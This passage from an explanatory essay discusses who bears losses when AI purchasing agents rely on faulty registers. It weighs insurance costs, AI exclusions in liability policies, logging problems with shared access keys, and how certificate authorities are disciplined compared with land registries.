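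Full cover would be expensive at such error rates. The expected loss on one invoice is 240, so an insurer that spends two-thirds of its premiums on claims, as American property insurers do, would have to charge about 360. The register in the earlier calculation cost 100 in total. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the premium would fall to about 12. Insurance is therefore better used to cover the mistakes that good checks miss than to replace the checks.

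Insurers have meanwhile been excluding AI from ordinary policies. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, drew up a broader clause excluding the use of AI from some professional and directors' policies. A firm that assumes its existing policy covers an AI purchasing agent should check it for such clauses.

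A claim also needs evidence of what the agent did. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6 per cent of organisations run their agents on shared access keys. If ten agents use one key, a directory's logs may not show which of them looked up the supplier, or whether the agent that paid had checked the directory.

### Where the digital registers fit

The grid from land law has room for all of these arrangements, though one column stays empty.

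| | No third party pays | A private company pays | A public fund pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each user settles the fact by tracing** | Certificate Transparency logs; most details at Companies House; npm and PyPI; the MCP Registry; Agent Name Service; AgentHub | Insurance for an agent's errors | None |
| **A register settles the fact** | Website certificates, apart from their narrow warranties; a company's existence at Companies House | Qualified attestations under eIDAS; European banks' check on payees | None |

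Most digital registers lack a useful guarantee, but not all of these work like recording offices. Website certificates are like Malaysia's land register, because the software accepts an entry without checking the evidence behind it, and the person who relied on a wrong entry usually bears the loss. Users of a recording office at least know that they still need to check.

The column is empty partly because many certificates and nearly all package listings are free, whereas land registries built their compensation funds from fees on valuable transactions. A single error can also affect hundreds of thousands of people in many countries, and no state has agreed to compensate them all.

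Certificate authorities face expulsion instead of compensation claims. Browser makers can end an authority's certificate business by removing its root from their lists, and they investigate in public. Mozilla's incident record, *eMudhra* (2026), was still open on 10 November. The threat is severe for a company that depends on selling certificates, as DigiNotar's bankruptcy shows. It is milder for one that earns 1 per cent of its revenue from them, although eMudhra's investors evidently feared wider damage. Expulsion also comes after the error and does not compensate the people who relied on the faulty certificate, so an agent's operator has to arrange its own cover or keep the sums at risk small.
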